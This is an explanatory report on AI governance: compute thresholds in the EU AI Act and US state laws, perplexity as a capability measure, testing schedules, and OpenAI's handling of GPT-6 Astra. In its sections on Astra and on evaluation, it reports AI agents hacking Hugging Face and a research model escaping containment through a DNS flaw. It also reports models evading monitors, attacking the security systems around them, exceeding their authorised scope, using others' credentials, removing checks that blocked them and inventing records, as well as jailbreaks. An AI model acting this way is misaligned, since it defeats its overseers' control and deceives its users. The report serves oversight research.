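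where *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

which is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both this parameter-based method and a hardware-based one. If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent of that speed, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days. An official who has both estimates can check one against the other.

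Training compute is harder to estimate for models with complex designs. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, its training would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold.

Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used for the main training run and for other work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples). A developer who used 9 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run and 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning would therefore exceed the threshold.

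### The presumption and how to rebut it

The AI Act treats training compute as a sign of capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk", and regulated more strictly, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators may use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish that a model has such capabilities, but they presume it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

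The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which incorporates the summer 2026 amendments (the Digital Omnibus) up to 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission must revise the threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make it necessary.

A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. This argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025), a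 law firm's summary of the same guidelines, adds that the provider bears the burden of proof and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk from the moment it met the conditions, so a provider cannot delay that status by raising a weak objection.

Rebuttal is difficult for a provider that notifies the Commission during training, because it has no finished model to test and can only forecast what the model will be able to do. The Commission considers expected capabilities, but a forecast that a very large model will be unimpressive is hard to substantiate, and a company has little reason to train a model it expects to be unimpressive.

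The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. A model is presumed to have a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model may therefore qualify even if it is not among the most capable, which makes sense because one fault in it could affect many people at once.

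A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### Duties before and after release

All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Training compute is therefore used to identify which providers must test their models, and the test results are meant to guide what happens next.

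Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to its notice on enforcement powers, it can demand information or access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and keeps these powers for when those fail.

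Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or when. Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the providers concerned have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security calls for testing throughout a model's life. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance. They might test whenever training compute reaches a certain amount, or before more people get access.

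Before releasing a model, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; attacks on computer systems; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators must try to elicit the model's full ability. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the model qualifies for lighter treatment because it resembles one already shown to be safe.

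After release, signatories must monitor how the model behaves in use and repeat the assessment if they have reason to think their original case for its safety no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed. Companies also have their own retesting rules.

The lighter treatment applies to one risk at a time. The signatory compares its new model with a reference model whose risks have already been found acceptable and whose design and safeguards it knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, and know of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies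 or safeguards that would increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the signatory does not need external evaluators for that risk.

This is a sensible way to save effort on a smaller or slightly altered version of a tested model. However, if the benchmarks are saturated, equal scores are weak evidence of equal capability, and the case for lighter testing depends on the signatory's knowledge of how it built the two models.

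The law also has a gap for models that a company does not release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer might therefore argue that it has no duties under the Act for a model it uses only for its own research.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The example model would need more than eight times as much training compute to reach it. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The threshold is part of California's definition of a frontier model, so a developer cannot contest the classification of a model above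 it, and officials cannot designate a model below it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models trained on a frontier model's output, but the state later amended the act to follow California's more closely.

### How capability outgrows compute

Training compute predicts capability well only if developers all turn operations into ability at about the same rate. That rate keeps improving. An earlier study by Epoch researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Using the data behind the Epoch index, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of improvement that was higher than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Even at one halving every eight months, the ability that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in the example would take only 1.5 × 10²⁴ two years later, which would fall below a threshold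 that stayed at 10²⁵.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was an early example of a model that was competitive with the leading models of its time but trained with less compute than the EU threshold. It used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons discussed the threshold in light of DeepSeek's efficient models.

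Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to reason at run time. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the operations. The EU guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, smaller and more efficient variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger models they came from did. The Act therefore still covers them, but there is a separate test for whether they belong in its stricter class.

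Other companies may also train a model further after its release. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original, which is 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the example model. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute, but a little fine-tuning can still add a specialised skill or remove a safeguard.

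A model trained with more compute is sometimes less capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. EU law would probably have treated the two alike, since both are likely to have exceeded 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A law with stricter duties at each higher level of compute could have regulated GPT-4.5 more strictly, even though it was the less capable model.

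Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. They reply that a threshold should be used only to select models for closer examination, not to decide how dangerous they are. Compute is easy to measure, hard to misjudge by a large factor, and available early. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing. The Act is consistent with this view. Under Recital 111, compute is "one of the relevant approximations" of capability, and regulators should supplement it with benchmarks.

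The reply works well for models above the threshold, because the tests that follow can correct a false alarm. It works less well for capable models below it, because the Commission isn't notified and nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. The Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to learn about it, usually after release. So the threshold can serve as a filter only if officials lower it as algorithms improve or look for strong models beneath it. But a lower threshold would also catch many unremarkable models, especially as computing gets cheaper.

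### Perplexity

An indicator that reflected better algorithms as well as larger budgets would avoid some of these problems. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should track how well their models predict text, compare the results, and use them in shared safety standards.

The measure applies to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. For each token in a test passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the examiner records the probability *p* that it gave to the correct one. Over *n* tokens,

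log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is 1.15 and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A lower figure means better predictions.

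Pachocki argues that nearly all of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning mostly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's results, which competitors would normally have to guess. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026), OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code kept out of training. Assuming the scores use natural logarithms, the table converts each one to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

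| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open mathematics problems |

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI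 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026).

Comparing models from different companies would be difficult because companies train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.125, its log-perplexity on that word is 2.08. Another might split the word into three tokens and give each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole word is the same, but the log-perplexity is 0.69 because it is averaged over three tokens. Researchers can correct for differences in tokens by dividing by the number of characters instead. Differences in training data are harder to remove, because a model trained on a lot of code will predict code well.

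The scale also has an unknown lower limit above zero, because text is never fully predictable. Pachocki expects small improvements near this limit to bring larger gains in intelligence. If the limit for OpenAI's sample were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the error above the limit, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. A regulator who didn't know the limit could mistake rapid progress for a slowdown.

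A low perplexity score also does not guarantee correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. For example, suppose one model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 on questions with two possible answers. Its perplexity is about 2.0, but its preferred answer is always wrong. A second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on three questions out of four and 0.01 on the fourth. It gets three of the four right, but its one confident mistake raises its perplexity to 3.4.

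For an overseer, perplexity's largest omission is everything that happens after the base model is trained. Mint's *Explained* (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in OpenAI's figures, although they were almost three years apart. Anyone who had tracked only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

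Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens. At the same perplexity, later models scored 6.9 points a year higher. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (95% confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have continued with perplexity held constant. The results hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which partly addresses the concern about OpenAI's choice of sample.

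If the same holds for the leading private models, a limit on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks this slowdown is far from certain. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more money into post-training and run-time reasoning, and might get more out of them than they do now. They might also keep perplexity artificially high. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

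Perplexity reflects improvements in training efficiency, which compute does not measure. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, therefore considers it a better basis than compute for pacing development, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. The AI Act already allows the Commission to supplement its compute threshold with other indicators. To use perplexity, officials would need a test passage that no developer had trained on. They would also get the score only once training was well under way, while a developer can report its planned compute before training starts.

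## How developers schedule tests, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A developer that expects to train a powerful model still has to decide when to test it. A single round of tests just before release may come too late, so company safety policies address when to test again.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

The earliest policies had numerical rules, mostly based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A developer that doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient increases its effective compute fourfold.

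| Developer | Original rule for retesting | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | October 2024: after a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. February 2026: Risk Reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | December 2023: whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: tests of new frontier models and of significant increases in capability, with no fixed multiple |
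| Google DeepMind | May 2024: an aim of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025: regular tests, with no fixed multiple |

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, OpenAI's original rule would have required a test about every 3.6 months, Anthropic's every 7 and Google DeepMind's every 9. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three-month clauses would therefore have applied before the compute rules. An advantage of compute rules is that testing speeds up when development does, but effective compute is hard to calculate and, like raw training compute, misses gains from run-time reasoning. A calendar rule catches improvements that need no large training run, such as a better harness.

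Anthropic still publishes its arguments about risk on a schedule, in its Risk Reports, but the schedule doesn't set a deadline for testing a particular model. Anthropic also assesses each major release in a system card. If a model finishes training just after a report's cut-off date and Anthropic doesn't release it, the company could use it internally for months before the next report covers it.

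OpenAI's wording is looser. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. "May" permits tests without requiring any, so an outsider could not use this sentence to show that OpenAI had missed one. Vague wording also has effects outside the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve such frameworks, points out that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements.

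### The arithmetic of delay

Whatever the schedule, a model can become more capable between one test and the next. If a measure doubles every *d* months and tests are *t* months apart, it grows between tests by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 1.7 times between quarterly tests and 2.8 times between half-yearly ones. A developer that wants to act before a model reaches some limit therefore has to set an alert level far enough below that limit to cover the growth between tests.

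Suppose a developer wants new safeguards in place before its models reach a time horizon of 40 hours. The table shows the highest test result at which the developer could safely wait for the next test.

| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Alert level if safeguards are ready | Alert level if safeguards take two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 34 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 17 hours |
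| 6 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 10 hours |

These levels assume exact measurements and steady growth. If the true horizon could be twice the estimate, the developer should halve every alert level. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so in this example a developer that tested every month or every quarter would be relying on alert levels that METR's current tasks can't measure well.

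Google DeepMind built this idea into its first framework, which called for early-warning tests that would flag a model if it might reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of testing over time, in which decision-makers tie policy to an estimate of how dangerous AI systems have become. Testing can fail because the estimate is biased or because it lags behind the real danger, so that decision-makers respond late when a threshold is crossed. Bova and colleagues trace both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities develop and to competition between developers. Their simulations illustrate how delays arise but do not estimate any real company's detection rate.

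A simpler calculation shows how the frequency of tests interacts with their quality. Suppose each test has a probability *q* of detecting a dangerous capability that is present, and the capability is equally likely to appear at any time between tests. If the results are independent, the average delay before detection is

*t*(1/*q* − 1/2)

With perfect tests, the average delay between a capability appearing and being detected is 1.5 months for quarterly testing and 3 months for half-yearly testing. If each test detects the capability only half the time, the average delays rise to 4.5 and 9 months, and the chance of detecting it within six months of its appearance is 75 per cent with quarterly tests and 50 per cent with half-yearly ones.

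A perfect test every six months would therefore be better than a mediocre one every three months. The calculation also overstates the benefit of frequent testing, because failures are often not independent. If evaluators miss a capability because their harness is poor, they will probably miss it again with the same harness three months later.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

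A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to a program's maker) for many well-protected real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

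### Astra's development and release

OpenAI had begun to slow its training before it reached any conclusion about Astra's capability. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

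The first step based on Astra's own test results came in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that showed large advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding.

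OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules required isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

The phrase "cannot rule out" means that evaluators do not have to prove a model is Critical before stronger controls apply. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra was Critical, the model would have stayed under weaker controls during several more weeks of testing. Acting on doubt also makes sense because failed tests are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

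Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, estimated that monitoring used roughly an extra 20 per cent of the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. At the time, many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement-learning run OpenAI had planned. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It restarted the large run on 28 August because the new safeguards were in place, not because any test had shown the model to be less capable than feared.

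On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra gained the ability to run code of its choice much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

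Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built a chain of exploits that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a malicious file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the flaws were real and Astra could not have memorised them. However, the examples in the announcement cover a browser and an operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate somewhat to classify the model. Given that doubt, it chose stricter safeguards, which Anthropic did not do when it had similar doubts about its automated-research threshold.

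OpenAI released Astra two days later with safeguards that make the ordinary version refuse advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access to the fuller capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The test results that led to the Critical rating describe the model with those fuller capabilities, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it if the safeguards work.

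The evidence that the safeguards work is less complete. On a set of jailbreaks designed to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusal training could not be the only safeguard. OpenAI also uses separate programs to block harmful requests and monitors accounts for misuse.

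OpenAI also considered what Astra might do without a malicious user. In tests inspired by the Hugging Face incident, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

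OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. The release therefore relied partly on monitoring, which had become less effective as the model became more capable. OpenAI considered the risk acceptable because Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

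None of these decisions depended on a general capability score. Astra's record on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles appeared on the day of its release, after OpenAI had classified the model and chosen its safeguards.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests.

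The problem was the model's propensity, not a newly crossed capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity level, and OpenAI had released it. A rule based only on capability levels would have given no reason to treat a similarly capable successor differently. As the case also shows, good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next, so developers should repeat alignment tests for each new version.

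Model behaviour also led to another pause that month. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account, describes how a research model in training got limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A testing schedule based on compute or months could not have prompted that pause, because the evidence came from watching the model during training.

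### Evaluation at three stages

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence throughout development. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

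OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main precaution is containment. Training environments for frontier models have no live internet access, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. OpenAI can also halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

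Developers evaluate models almost continuously during research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This helps developers notice problems sooner, but only those the monitors can detect.

The risk rises when staff start using a model, because they may give it access to the internet, internal messages, code and infrastructure. Starting with Astra, OpenAI has required models to pass alignment tests before internal use, and it restricts access at first, before giving more staff access to them as coding agents. It also has other AI agents audit the models by varying tasks and environments to search for misbehaviour. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing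 replacement records without telling the user.

External deployment exposes a model to many more users, some of them malicious, so safeguards there must cover misuse as well as misalignment. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in customers' work as it does internally. Monitoring makes evaluation harder because when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't observe what the model would have done next.

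These checks mainly concern behaviour, but OpenAI also measures how much its models contribute to the company's research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's estimate that its agents produced more than three days of research output for every human day.

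The details support a more modest conclusion. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. This fits the low rates of unassisted success that OpenAI reported in November. Staff ran more experiments per person in August than in any earlier month on record, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't all be credited to agents.

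The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 30, and have uncertain results on the other 30. The chart would show a success rate of 57 per cent (40 of the 70 clear outcomes), although the true rate could be between 40 and 70 per cent. The upper figure matters as much as the published one to an overseer watching for a dangerous acceleration.

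### Outside testers

OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, interpreted the results and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry works this way. A developer has the best access to its own models, but it also loses money when it delays a release. The Preparedness Framework doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because the leaders who want to release a product can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

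Government institutes provide one kind of outside check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's experts took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests.

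OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own external testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the safeguards customers would encounter. Transformer also objects that the company had no obligation to act on AISI's findings. An institute that tests a model just before release can discover that it is dangerous or has weak safeguards, but learns little about how the model behaved in training or what the developer's staff used it for.

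Private evaluators sometimes start earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early versions of GPT-5 so that they could use their own methods to test its hacking, laboratory planning and deception. This gives the developer less control over which tests are run, but the teams still see only the versions and information that the developer provides.

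Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give such evaluators access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations for a pilot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, depending on their task, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

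| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work covertly against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions, over four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; scope of a second assessment, of the monitors, not yet settled |
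| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators can investigate questions that a government tester who has only the finished model cannot. Apollo, for example, can examine training data and intermediate versions to find out whether OpenAI unintentionally rewarded deception. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

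Critics argue that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to speak to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee might therefore be unable to report a concealed problem without OpenAI knowing.

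OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. These arrangements are reasonable for protecting secrets, but they leave OpenAI in control of much of the evidence about itself.

Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI may withhold or redact supporting evidence for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

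In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz points out a more basic gap, which is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could find that the alignment tests are excellent without learning whether the company's leaders acted on the results. Transluce and OpenAI intend to address part of this gap in early 2027 with another assessment, lasting about eight weeks, that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

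## Faulty tests and models that recognise a test

Even frequent testing will mislead developers if the test is faulty or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. In 2026, audits found serious faults in several well-known benchmarks, including the one most developers used to report their progress in programming.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of something to fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI released it in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones from an earlier benchmark.

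By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found that flawed tests or descriptions made 59.4 per cent of these problems extremely difficult or impossible for even an excellent programmer to solve.

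This percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and such a selection is bound to include impossible problems. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models may have been close to the highest score possible without cheating.

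Most of the flawed tests required something the problem description didn't mention. In one problem, a function had to be named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, though the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too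 much. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

Faulty tests and leaked answers distort benchmark scores more together than separately. Suppose 16 of a benchmark's 100 problems have faulty tests. One model solves 80 of the 84 sound problems and none of the faulty ones. Another solves only 76 of the sound problems, but leaked answers let it pass 8 of the faulty ones. The second model scores 84 to the first model's 80, although it is worse at programming.

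Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had previously estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems contained errors and described this rate as relatively low.

### Errors in the replacements

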